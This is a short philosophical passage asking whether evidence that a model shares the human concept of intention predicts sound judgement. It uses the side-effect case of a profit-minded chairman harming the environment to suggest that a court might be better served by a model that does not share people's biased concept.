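Evidence that a model had the human concept of intention would be some reason to expect sensible judgements in situations nobody thought to test. The model could still judge unreliably, because people with the same concept misread stories and are swayed by outcomes. Most people also say that the chairman who cared only about profit harmed the environment intentionally. A court that needs to distinguish what a defendant aimed at from what he only foresaw might be better off with a model that doesn't share people's concept in this respect.
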